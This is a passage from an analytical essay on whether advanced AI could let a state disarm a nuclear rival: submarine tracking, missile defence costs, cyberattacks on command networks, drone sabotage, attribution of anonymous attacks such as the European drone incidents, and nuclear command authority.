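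But the searches may not be independent. Suppose all four submarines share a design, and the attacker believes it has discovered a sound that the design always makes. There is a 90 percent chance that the attacker is right and finds every submarine. Otherwise it finds none. Each submarine still has a 90 percent chance of being found, but the chance of finding all four is now 90 percent instead of 66 percent.

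Building more of the same submarine would not help against this shared weakness. Increasing the fleet from four to eight would reduce the attacker's chance of finding them all from 66 to 43 percent if the searches were independent, but with the shared weakness it would stay at 90 percent. The defender would do better to add a different kind of weapon, such as mobile launchers. If the attacker had an 80 percent chance of destroying all the launchers by an unrelated method, its chance of complete success would fall to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent.

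Relying on the shared weakness is also risky for the attacker, because all four submarines escape if the theory about the sound is wrong. When independent searches fail, usually only one does. With the other numbers from the large invasion, a 10 percent chance that the whole fleet survives gives an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 100, or 8.1. That exceeds the attacker's gain of 5, so the invasion would not be worthwhile even with a 90 percent chance of finding every submarine.

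### Intercepting the missiles

An attacker that failed to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons could try to shoot down the missiles launched in retaliation. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says he thinks robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites as a precedent an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent. That rate is impressive against conventional weapons, but it would let three of 300 missiles through, and three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities.

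Long-range missiles are also much harder to stop. They travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and the defence has less than half an hour to detect them, predict their paths and hit them. Submarines can fire from unexpected directions, and a missile can release decoys that look like warheads and cost much less than an interceptor. AI could get better at recognising decoys, but Winter-Levy notes that it would have to learn from observed missile tests, which a rival can manipulate.

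According to Pimpale's longer essay, the United States has only 44 interceptors that can stop incoming warheads, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting. If their misses were independent, firing four at each warhead would stop it about 96 percent of the time, and the 44 interceptors could cover eleven warheads. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

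The main argument that AI could improve missile defence is about cost. Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defence loses an arms race even if every interceptor works. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a less advanced rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defence would win. AI could lower prices by doing the engineering, testing and paperwork that account for much of the spending on rockets and satellites.

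The argument is sound in principle, but the example assumes that the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, which is a lot. Pimpale's article predicts a fall of about tenfold for military hardware by the mid-2030s, which would only make the two weapons equally expensive. Even a tenfold fall looks difficult, given the article's figures for two rocket companies. Research takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending and administration 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of this for free, the remaining costs, mostly of making and launching the rockets, would still be 31 to 51 percent of current spending, so total costs would fall only two- or threefold. Pimpale expects AI to reduce those remaining costs too, and to save more on military products, which involve more paperwork. But for total costs to fall tenfold, the remaining costs would have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

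Interceptors in space are meant to hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its decoys, but at any moment most of them are above the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an internet forum post, says the United States would need more than 1,600 in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and many more for a faster one. Pimpale thinks a superpower could eventually afford about 100,000. At 1,600 per missile, that many could stop about 62 missiles fired together from one area. AI might design faster interceptors that cover more ground, but today's ratio favours a defender that retaliates with many missiles at once.

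A perfect missile defense would still leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross oceans. Fearon and Winter-Levy both mention smuggling as another option, and Ukraine's 2025 strike on Russian bombers showed that a weaker country can get weapons deep into a stronger one unnoticed. These methods are slower and less reliable than missiles, but an attacker would have to be confident of stopping them all.

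### Cyberattacks on command networks

Surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch. Governments therefore have networks for nuclear command, control and communications, which warn of attacks, carry orders to the forces and let leaders consult. The American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch. Amodei worries that AI could hack such satellites or deceive the people who operate nuclear weapons.

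Cyberattack may be the most serious threat to the survival of retaliatory forces, because a new technique can spread as software in days, whereas filling an ocean with sensors would take years. Winter-Levy regards it as the most plausible way for AI to damage a nuclear command network, and the hardest to assess. These networks almost certainly have weak points, and AI is already good at finding flaws in software. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) adds that an attacker could use AI-enabled conventional weapons against the same networks.

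A defender can make this very difficult by using many separate networks with different software and radio frequencies, including some links that use no digital technology. It can also disconnect important systems from outside networks (air-gapping). Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground and might survive even a direct hit by a large nuclear weapon. AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws, although Amodei doubts that a country could protect itself against a rival with much more powerful AI.

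The attacker also has to get into these networks and stay there unnoticed. If the defender discovers the intrusion, it may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming and raise its alert level, which would make its weapons harder to destroy. A more realistic aim is to delay retaliation for minutes or hours. Even Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to take over a warning system outright, but expects AI to find ways to confuse or slow it. A delay would help only if the attacker could find and destroy the remaining weapons in that time. Britain and Russia have also arranged for retaliation if their leaders are dead or cut off.

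Fearon uses cyberattack to show how the wider debate can go wrong. If someone suggests that AI could break into a command network, the defender can air-gap it. If someone then suggests that AI could brainwash the operators, there may be no good answer, but a country in that situation would have many problems besides protecting its missiles. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that physics allows, no defence can be good enough and no policy makes sense. This is a fair criticism of arguments that rely on unspecified future inventions, but it does not apply to Pimpale, who names particular technologies and states what they would have to cost.

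### Sabotage by small drones

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggests that millions or billions of mouse-sized autonomous drones could slip into a country, find its nuclear forces and sabotage them before anyone noticed. A conqueror might prefer this to a nuclear first strike, which would contaminate the conquered land.

Aschenbrenner does not explain how such drones would be powered or what they would do on arrival. A mouse-sized drone can carry very little fuel or explosive. Pruet and colleagues list better batteries among the advances that could put pressure on nuclear forces, which suggests that endurance is a limit. A small drone might damage a parked bomber or a launcher's tyres and antennas. It could do little damage to a hardened silo and could not reach a submarine deep in the Atlantic.

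Using so many drones would also make the operation hard to hide. If the attacker sent a million drones and each had a one in 100,000 chance of being discovered, the defender would find about ten on average, and its chance of finding none would be less than one in 20,000. After a discovery, the defender could search its bases and send its launchers and submarines out on patrol. It could also protect its bases beforehand with closed shelters, nets and sensors, which it probably needs anyway against ordinary drones.

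The proposal is more plausible as part of a larger attack. Drones could damage bombers and radio masts while missiles hit the silos and a cyberattack delayed the response. But a plan with more parts gives the defender more chances to detect it early, and every part has to begin at nearly the same time.

### Why small arsenals are more vulnerable

The four methods are more dangerous together than separately. For example, a first strike would not have to destroy every weapon if missile defences could intercept the missiles that survived. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that neither a first strike nor missile defence is likely to succeed alone, but that the two might work together.

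How many of the defender's warheads get through depends heavily on the size of its arsenal. If, hypothetically, a first strike destroyed 95 percent of the warheads and missile defences stopped 80 percent of the rest, each warhead would have a 1 percent chance of getting through. A small arsenal, about the size of North Korea's, would therefore be expected to deliver far fewer warheads than a large one.

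| | Large arsenal | Small arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads before the attack | 1,000 | 60 |
| Average number that survive the first strike | 50 | 3 |
| Average number that reach the attacker | 10 | 0.6 |
| Chance that at least one reaches the attacker | Over 99.9% | 45% |

These odds assume that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. But many warheads share a submarine or a base, which makes the attacker more likely to destroy all of them and also more likely to leave many intact. The large arsenal still protects its owner. An attacker facing the small one has slightly better than even odds of escaping retaliation, but few leaders would consider a 45 percent chance of losing a city safe.

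How much that protects the defender depends on what the attacker can tolerate. Winter-Levy describes a long-running debate about this. Many academics think 10 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would do so much damage that destroying the other 90 percent would hardly matter. American governments have long favoured "damage limitation" because they think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In the deterrence condition, damage limitation reduces L even when it cannot reduce s to zero. If an attacker valued the loss of a city or two at 20 instead of 100, the small arsenal would still create an expected loss of 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 20, or 7.3, which is only slightly more than the gain of 5.

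The quality of the defender's own AI also matters. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that China would remain secure despite having fewer warheads than Russia, because it could use its own AI to improve its forces. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no AI industry, so its weapons might mainly give it more time while its economy fell further behind. The post considers the smaller nuclear powers much more vulnerable to a disarming attack. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt one.

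The smaller nuclear powers differ a lot in how hard their forces would be to find. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker would have to find only one, but it could be anywhere in a very large area of ocean. Pakistan has many more launchers, but they are in one country that satellites can watch.

### The race between attack and adaptation

A method of attack that would work against a defender's forces today may fail against the forces it has five years later. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore compare how fast the attacker turns progress in AI into military power with how fast the defender adapts. If the attacker is faster, a window of vulnerability opens in which a disarming attack might succeed. Suppose an attacker needs three years to build a new tracking system and the defender needs two to make its launchers harder to find. If the defender notices the project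 at the start, it finishes a year before the attacker, but if it notices only after two years, it is exposed for a year.

Whether the defender notices depends on the technology. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit or sensors across an ocean would be hard to hide. But if the United States used AI to get more out of satellite images it already collected, Winter-Levy warns, rivals might see no change. A sudden, secret advance is therefore a greater threat to mobile launchers than a large construction project is, while defenders would probably have years of warning about missile defences.

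Nuclear deterrence has survived earlier inventions partly because they arrived gradually. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a hypothetical in which the United States acquired fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been tempted to attack before the Soviet Union could diversify its nuclear forces, and the Soviet Union would have been tempted to strike first. AI might create a similar situation by compressing decades of weapons research into a few years.

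Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five more years to become able to disarm a rival. The defender could build decoys and tunnels fairly quickly, but Pimpale expects the leading country to learn to defeat such countermeasures faster than the defender can produce new ones. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s, when AI can do most computer programming. AI may reach that point sooner, since Amodei wrote in early 2026 that it was already writing much of Anthropic's code. But the leading country would still have to launch satellites and test sensors at sea, and Pimpale accepts that research would eventually have to wait for experiments, no matter how capable the AI was.

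Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case if AI progresses no faster than governments can follow, because the attacker has to defeat every method of retaliation and the defender needs only one to work. They are less confident about a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Lalwani says this could change the assessment. Even then, the attacker would need time to test new weapons, change its plans and train people, but the defender's bureaucracy might be just as slow to respond.

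Adaptation can also be dangerous, since launchers that drive faster have more accidents. A frightened government may also adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This protects missiles in silos, whose positions are known, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. SIPRI warns that fear of falling behind could push states toward this policy. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) concludes that states confident in their second-strike capability seem less likely to build AI into their forces in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. Better protection for submarines and launchers could therefore make both accidental war and deliberate attack less likely.

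### An attack that nobody can test

An attacker might have a working method without knowing that it works. It could practise tracking its own submarines, but those would not use the enemy's secret countermeasures. It could test malicious software on a copy of the enemy's network, but the copy would be only as accurate as the information from the attacker's spies. Testing the software on the real network might look like the start of a nuclear attack.

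An attacker could not rehearse the entire operation under realistic conditions, and even 50 successful rehearsals out of 50 would leave doubt about the real attack. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 5.8 percent, just below the roughly 6 percent at which the large invasion becomes worthwhile.

Leaders might also refuse to attack for other reasons. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union and did not use them to stop the Soviets from building their own. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders doubted that the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack and did not want another war. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could weaken this restraint by allowing much smaller warheads, which might cut deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. But fewer deaths would not make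 the attack more certain to succeed, and the attacker's cities would still be at risk.

A government that fears a rival will soon overtake it may attack despite these doubts. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI. Even if a disarming attack is technically impossible, a state could attack because it fears that a rival will soon be capable of one. Shanahan similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI that could reliably find submarines would erode a state's confidence that it could retaliate. The state could lose that confidence before any of its submarines were attacked.

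### Acting before deterrence fails

A country that expects to lose its second-strike capability could try to stop its rival from building the AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. In Delaney's summary of their argument, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if one of them alone develops superintelligence, so they will prevent it by force, with cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on the computers and power supplies that AI training needs. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead.

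According to Pruet and colleagues, if AI improves gradually, a lagging country loses more by starting a conflict than by staying behind. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, an early attack may seem less harmful than waiting. Suppose sabotage and its consequences would do the lagging country 30 units of harm, while a rival with decisive power would do it 80. If sabotage always works, it makes sense once the rival has more than a 37.5 percent chance of gaining such power. If it works only half the time, that chance has to be above 75 percent.

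Timing and secrecy make those odds hard to judge. Pimpale argues that sabotage helps only if it comes early, because once the lead is large the rival has already trained its most capable systems. But early on, a government would have the least evidence that the danger was real. Physical attacks on data centres or researchers would also be likely to start a war, possibly with a nuclear-armed country. If Fearon is right that AI cannot end nuclear vulnerability, the lagging country would be risking war to stop its rival from gaining an invulnerability that AI could not provide.

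*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A treaty could limit interceptors, satellites or the computing power used for weapons research, but Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign one, since only its rival would benefit. That may be too pessimistic, because a leading country that feared sabotage, or feared a rival ready to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, would also gain something from an agreement.

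In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare to get through the arrival of advanced AI safely, whoever develops it first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This strategy needs no agreement with the rival. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, much as measures that made nuclear forces harder to destroy helped to stabilise the Cold War.

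A nuclear-armed country that is behind in AI would be sensible to make similar preparations even if a disarming attack is unlikely. Decoys, additional patrols and separate communications cost far less than a war, and the government can add them without guessing when a rival's AI will become dangerous. Amodei also wants nuclear-armed democracies to strengthen their deterrents, but warns that nobody knows which defences would work against an AI much more capable than any that exists today.

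## Identifying who ordered the attack

A defender whose missiles survive still needs to know which country to aim them at. In open conquest this should be easy, because nobody can hold territory secretly. An occupier has to guard its new border, supply its machines with spare parts, and eventually use the land, for example to mine copper or generate solar power. Whoever does these things either ordered the attack or is working with whoever did.

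The defender can also wait until it identifies the attacker, because a submarine can retaliate a month after an invasion as well as on the first day. An attacker that hides for a few weeks and then moves in has therefore only delayed the risk of retaliation. With the numbers from the large invasion, the attacker would need about a 94 percent chance of staying anonymous permanently for the invasion to be worthwhile, which no state that planned to mine or settle the land could expect.

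### Ways to stay hidden for a while

Even temporary doubt about who ordered an attack can help the attacker. The soldiers who entered Ukraine in March 2014 wore no insignia, and Russia at first denied involvement. It revealed its role only after it had taken control of Crimea, which it annexed the same month. Robots could make it easier to hide who is responsible, since they have no accent to recognise and can't be questioned after capture.

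Attribution, or establishing who carried out or ordered an attack, could also fail in other ways. An attacker could give its robots to a separatist movement that then declares a republic. The republic would openly hold the land, while the sponsor denied giving any orders. An attacker could also hack or capture a third country's machines, and investigators would trace the wreckage to that country. The launch site can mislead investigators too, because an attack can be launched from inside the target country, as when Ukrainian drones that took off in Russia hit Russian bombers in 2025.

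Anonymity is probably most useful to an attacker before an invasion. For months before it, unexplained drones could damage radars, close airports and follow missile submarines out of port. The invasion would reveal who had sent them, but by then the defender would have weaker forces and would have punished nobody. Europe has recently had a mild version of this problem.

### Unexplained drones over Europe

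On 22 September 2025, suspected drones closed Copenhagen Airport for four hours and disrupted 190 flights. *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe* (Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn, 2026), a report for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, treats this as part of a much larger pattern. It maps 144 suspected sightings between 2024 and 2026, according to WTOP News' *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe and likely launched drones* (2026). Some were over Dutch and Belgian bases that probably store American nuclear bombs, and others were over Île Longue, the home port of France's missile submarines.

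Edwards and colleagues think it highly likely that the Kremlin ran a drone campaign, and likely that some drones took off from the "shadow fleet", tankers of unclear ownership that help Russia avoid sanctions. Much of their evidence is circumstantial. Tracking data can place a tanker off the Danish coast on the night of a sighting, but can't show that anyone launched a drone from it.

It isn't even clear how many of the drones existed. The Dutch news outlets Trouw and Dronewatch examined 61 sightings from the autumn of 2025 and found no confirmation of a hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. Some of the objects over Copenhagen may have been ordinary aircraft. Edwards and colleagues reasonably reply that many real drones would go unconfirmed because Europe's radars are so bad at detecting small, low-flying ones. They add that the confusion fits Russia's methods, but this makes their theory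 hard to disprove, because confirmed and unconfirmed sightings both count in its favour.

Official investigations have established little about who sent the drones. Denmark's military confirmed drones in Danish airspace but did not link them to Russia. British investigators found nothing that conclusively tied Russia to the drones over four air bases in Britain, and in July 2026 the French were still investigating Île Longue. Jonny Lindfors, Sweden's military representative to NATO, told the Associated Press that it was reasonable to assume Russia was launching drones from the shadow fleet, but that it was often "almost impossible" to attribute them to anyone. Vladimir Putin denies that Russia is waging a sabotage campaign in Europe.

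The best evidence so far comes from an attempted attack at Leipzig/Halle Airport, where a drone carrying explosives was found near a Ukrainian cargo plane on 4 August 2026. By 7 August, American intelligence reportedly believed it was Russian, though Germany's interior minister would say only that a state was behind it (Fornusek, *Germany finds another drone linked to Leipzig airport incident, media reports*). A week later, investigators found another drone in a field, with what they suspected was military explosive (The Straits Times, *German investigators find third drone, explosives after failed airport attack*).

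Germany formally blamed Russia on 1 September, four weeks after the attempt. The interior minister cited police findings, intelligence, and components and explosives known from other Russian operations, but said "low-level" agents had apparently carried out the plan (Los Angeles Times' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026)). Russia's ambassador called the accusation absurd and said it was a provocation meant to help Kyiv, according to Anews' *Crashed drone near German air base may have carried explosives* (2026).

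Edwards and colleagues divide attribution into three questions: where the hardware came from, who launched it, and whether the Kremlin was directing a campaign. The answers can differ a lot within a single case.

| Incident | Whose hardware? | Who launched it? | Who ordered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, September 2025 | Unknown, and possibly no drone at all | Unknown, with some suspicion of a tanker | Unknown |
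| Drone near the French carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, February 2026 | Russian, according to the Swedish military | A Russian spy ship | Sweden blamed Russia |
| Drone shot down over Romania, July 2026 | A Russian Shahed | Presumably Russian forces | Unclear whether anyone meant it to enter Romania |
| Leipzig, August 2026 | Home-made, with familiar components | Probably low-level agents | Russian state bodies, according to Germany |

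The Romanian case shows why wreckage alone is not enough to establish that someone ordered a drone across a border. OSW (2026), a Polish think tank, reports that Russian drones have entered Romanian airspace 33 times since 2022. It also reports that Russia has attacked targets in Ukraine near the Romanian border more than 100 times, so some of the drones could have strayed.

A victim may also fail to notice an attack. In September 2026 a farmer found a broken drone near Wunstorf, the base for all of Germany's A400M military transport planes, and police later found suspected explosives a few metres away. Investigators think the drone may have been there for up to two years (The Insider's *Drone and suspected explosives found near Bundeswehr base*).

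### Hiding behind a likelier suspect

An attacker can hide more easily when the victim has other enemies. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modeled this problem mathematically in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. They had cyberattacks in mind, but the model would also apply to drones of uncertain origin.

In the model, several potential attackers face one defender. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all its evidence, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The signal can lead the defender to perceive an attack when there was none (a false alarm), miss a real one (a detection failure), or blame the wrong attacker (misidentification).

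The defender wants to punish the guilty party but pays a heavy cost for punishing an innocent one. If y is the benefit of retaliating, as a fraction of that cost, the defender retaliates against a suspect only when

probability that the suspect is guilty > 1 − y

If the harm of punishing an innocent country is four times the benefit of retaliating, y is 0.25 and the defender has to be more than 75 percent sure who ordered the attack before it retaliates.

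The main result is that attackers unintentionally help each other. If North Korea starts attacking more often, the victim will suspect it more, and everyone else less, after any new attack. The others then have less to fear, so they attack more often too. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

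This feedback does not grow without limit, because how suspicious each attacker looks depends on how aggressive it is compared with the others. If every attacker doubled its attacks, each would look at least as guilty as before and face just as much retaliation. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always has exactly one equilibrium, a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. But a defender can't deter its enemies one at a time, because watching only the most dangerous one makes it safer for a less aggressive one to attack.

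### When better detection weakens deterrence

Better sensors can weaken deterrence. In one of the paper's examples, Iran has two possible attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. With its original sensors, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks, and the rest look Israeli. It also misses a third of Saudi Arabia's attacks, while another third look Saudi and the last third look Israeli. An attack that looks Saudi must therefore be Saudi, and one that looks Israeli has a 76 percent chance of being Israeli. Because Iran retaliates in both cases, Israel passes up a fifth of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia passes up half.

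Now suppose Iran improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi now has only a 38 percent chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for attacks that look Saudi. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran can be only 62 percent sure that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli, and it stops retaliating for those as well. Israel and Saudi Arabia then both attack whenever they can, and Iran never retaliates, although it detects more attacks than before.

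In another example, North Korea is the only suspect. American investigators learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but they find it in just a quarter of its attacks. They now think an apparent attack without the code is more likely to be a false alarm, so they retaliate less often in those cases. Because this weakens the threat of retaliation, North Korea takes 33 percent of its opportunities to attack, up from 25 percent.

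A defender should still investigate attacks. Baliga and colleagues show that reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks when the defender can tell who made them. A country worried about anonymous robots should therefore be wary of sensors that detect many more machines without helping to identify their owner. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three researchers, recommends retaliating hard when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't.

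The model applies less well to open conquest. It allows for only one round of evidence, whereas an occupier provides more every day it stays. It also assumes that the defender would retaliate if it knew who ordered the attack, which is uncertain when retaliation would be nuclear. The risks it describes are most relevant to sabotage and to small seizures by proxies.

### How often investigators find the culprit

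Past terrorist attacks give some reason to think that hiding who ordered an attack is harder than it sounds. In *The Sham of All Fears*, Lieber and Press (2013) asked whether a state could give a nuclear weapon to terrorists and remain anonymous. Nobody has done this, so they studied a decade of ordinary terrorist attacks. Investigators identified the group responsible for about three-quarters of the attacks that killed at least 100 people. For attacks that killed ten or more on the territory of the United States or a major ally, they identified the group in 36 of 37 cases.

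Those figures are only for the groups that carried out the attacks, not for any government behind them. Lieber and Press argue that finding the sponsor would also be simple, because a government would trust a nuclear weapon only to a group it had worked with for years, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. Of the states that sponsored terrorism, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. This is a good argument, but it relies on a short list of suspects rather than a measured success rate.

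The victim of a robot army would also have few suspects. Very few countries could build 20,000 matching combat robots and move them to a border, and intelligence agencies would probably have watched the factories for years. There would be many more suspects if the attack used a handful of home-made drones with 3D-printed parts.

Investigators identify attackers less often when fewer people die. They succeeded in only 40 percent of incidents that killed four people or fewer, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a summary by Lieber and Press, attributes this pattern to governments searching harder after worse attacks. A government that had lost a whole district would search very hard even if nobody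 had died. It might not search as hard after a year of attacks that broke radars and closed runways.

Using machines in an attack could also deprive investigators of their best sources. In the cases Lieber and Press studied, governments found the culprits mostly through phone intercepts, informants and tips from allies, and much less through laboratory work. These methods depend on people talking. In the Leipzig case, German media reported that one suspect had been in contact with Russian military intelligence for years. An attack that software planned and robots carried out would involve fewer people whom an agency could overhear or bribe, although someone would still have to build and transport the robots.

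### How certain a leader would have to be

Suppose unmarked robots occupy a valley, and the defender suspects two countries, A and B. Before examining any wreckage, its intelligence service estimates a 60 percent chance that A ordered the attack and a 40 percent chance that B did, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Engineers then find a guidance chip that is four times as likely to turn up if A is guilty as if B is. Multiplying the odds by four gives 6 to 1, so the probability that A ordered the attack is 6/7, or about 86 percent.

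A six-in-seven probability that country A ordered the attack would be enough for sanctions, but a nuclear strike on A would carry a one-in-seven chance of hitting the wrong country. If the defender starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 that A is guilty, being 95 percent sure (odds of 19 to 1) requires evidence that is about 12.7 times as likely if A is guilty as if A is innocent. Being 99 percent sure requires evidence that is 66 times as likely.

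A second clue as strong as the chip would raise the probability that A is guilty to 96 percent, but only if the two clues were independent. They wouldn't be if B had copied both to frame A. Even a single clue is much weaker evidence when it could be forged. Suppose the chip turns up in 80 percent of A's attacks and normally in 20 percent of B's. If B plants it often enough to raise its own figure to 60 percent, the chip is only a third more likely to turn up in an attack by A than in one by B, and the probability that A is guilty falls from 86 to 67 percent. Familiar components, like those in Leipzig, are therefore weaker evidence than they look, unless investigators also have evidence that is hard to fake.

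No government has said how sure it would have to be of the attacker's identity before retaliating. Under the rule in the model, 95 percent is the right standard if striking the wrong country is twenty times as bad as retaliating is good. A mistaken nuclear strike could easily be worse than that, because it might kill millions of people who had nothing to do with the attack, their government might retaliate, and the real attacker would still have the valley. Investigators do sometimes blame the wrong country. In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for intrusions into its military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions seemed to originate. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

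Lieber and Press doubt that leaders would be so careful after a catastrophe. As The Wilson Quarterly reports, they ask whether Israel, after a nuclear attack by Hezbollah, would spare Iran because it was still unsure who had supplied the bomb. It probably would not, but a government that had lost one valley would have less reason to act on a guess and more time to investigate. An attacker could therefore expect uncertainty to protect it most in small seizures, where the nuclear threat is already weakest. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) warns that even with good methods for tracing nuclear material, it is uncertain whether anonymous attacks can be deterred.

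Less drastic responses need less proof. After Leipzig, Germany closed the Russian consulate in Bonn, ended the lease of a Russian cultural centre in Berlin and proposed new sanctions (German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by Foreign Minister Wadephul at a joint press conference* (2026)). Germany could reverse all of these if it turned out to be wrong about who was responsible.

### Machines that nobody ordered to attack

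Investigators might establish whose robots crossed the border and still not know who, if anyone, ordered the attack. A hacker could have taken control, an officer could have acted alone, or the software could have misinterpreted its instructions. If an AI that belonged to no state controlled the robots, no government would be to blame.

The guilty government has a reason to claim one of these excuses. A reader raised a similar case with Press, in which a state such as Pakistan or Iran sponsors an attack and then blames a small, expendable part of its own security forces. Press predicted that if an adviser suggested this plan to Iran's supreme leader, the leader would have the adviser hanged, because no sane ruler would bet the country's survival on a furious enemy accepting the excuse.

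That argument is convincing for nuclear bombs, which governments guard closely and count one by one, but less so for robots. A country might own a million robots, all running software that outsiders could attack, so a claim that hackers had seized a few hundred might well be true. The reader also pointed out that the United States punished Pakistan only mildly after finding Osama bin Laden living there, even though part of the state had probably sheltered him.

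One response is to hold the robots' owner responsible, whoever ordered the attack. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposes a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate against the state whose nuclear material terrorists had used, even if that state had not given it to them. Levi, in a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers how to make governments guard their weapons better and how to deter them from handing any over. A similar rule for robots would give their owners a strong reason to secure the software and install a reliable way to shut it down.

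The rule would be reckless, however, if the penalty were nuclear retaliation. Anyone who could hack A's robots and send them into B could get B to destroy A. The rule would also be unfair to a country that had only built and sold the machines, or whose territory they had crossed. Compensation, sanctions or destroying the robots would be more sensible penalties for carelessness.

A seizure of land allows a better test, because the robots' owner can still reverse it. The defender could give the owner a few days to return the land and either shut down the robots or help destroy them. A government that had truly lost control would have strong reason to agree. One that refused, or moved its own people in, would be responsible for the occupation from then on, whoever gave the first order. The test works less well if the owner stalls by pretending to search for the fault, and it doesn't work for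 sabotage, which leaves nothing to give back.

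## Human authority over the decision to retaliate

Once a defender knows who took its land, someone has to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Very few people have command authority, the legal and practical power to order nuclear use. An attacker that cannot destroy the missiles or hide its identity may therefore try to kill, deceive or win over those people. Doing so would lower w in the deterrence condition, the chance that someone with authority orders retaliation.

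### Who can order a nuclear strike

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares the arrangements for authorizing the use of nuclear weapons in all nine nuclear-armed states. Much about these arrangements is secret, and governments may have changed some details since 2019.

| State | Who decides | Who else takes part | If the leader is dead or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president alone | Officers check that the order is genuine but cannot veto it | The vice president, then the Speaker of the House and others in a legal order |
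| Russia | The president | The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who may have to add their own codes | The prime minister, with no official rule after that |
| China | The Central Military Commission, whose chairman, Xi Jinping, probably decides alone | Military staff pass on the order | No known procedure |
| France | The president alone | The head of the president's military staff probably confirms the order with a code | The president of the Senate, plus secret emergency arrangements |
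| United Kingdom | The prime minister | Two officials, one military and one civilian, check the order | Up to three ministers whom the prime minister secretly appoints |
| India | The prime minister, who chairs a council of senior ministers | The national security adviser probably checks the order | Alternative chains of command, with no public details |
| Pakistan | A committee of ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister | The committee seeks consensus, but a majority is enough | The foreign minister, then other civilians, with a soldier only at the seventh level |

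The American procedure is the best known. If satellites or radars detect a possible attack, the president holds an emergency conference with the defence secretary and other advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The president chooses from a book of strike options, which a military aide carries in a satchel, and uses a code from a card to prove his or her identity to officers at the Pentagon. The officers turn the order into a coded message of about 150 characters, containing the plan, its timing and the codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. At least two people in each launch crew check the message. Firing land-based missiles normally takes four people turning keys in two bunkers.

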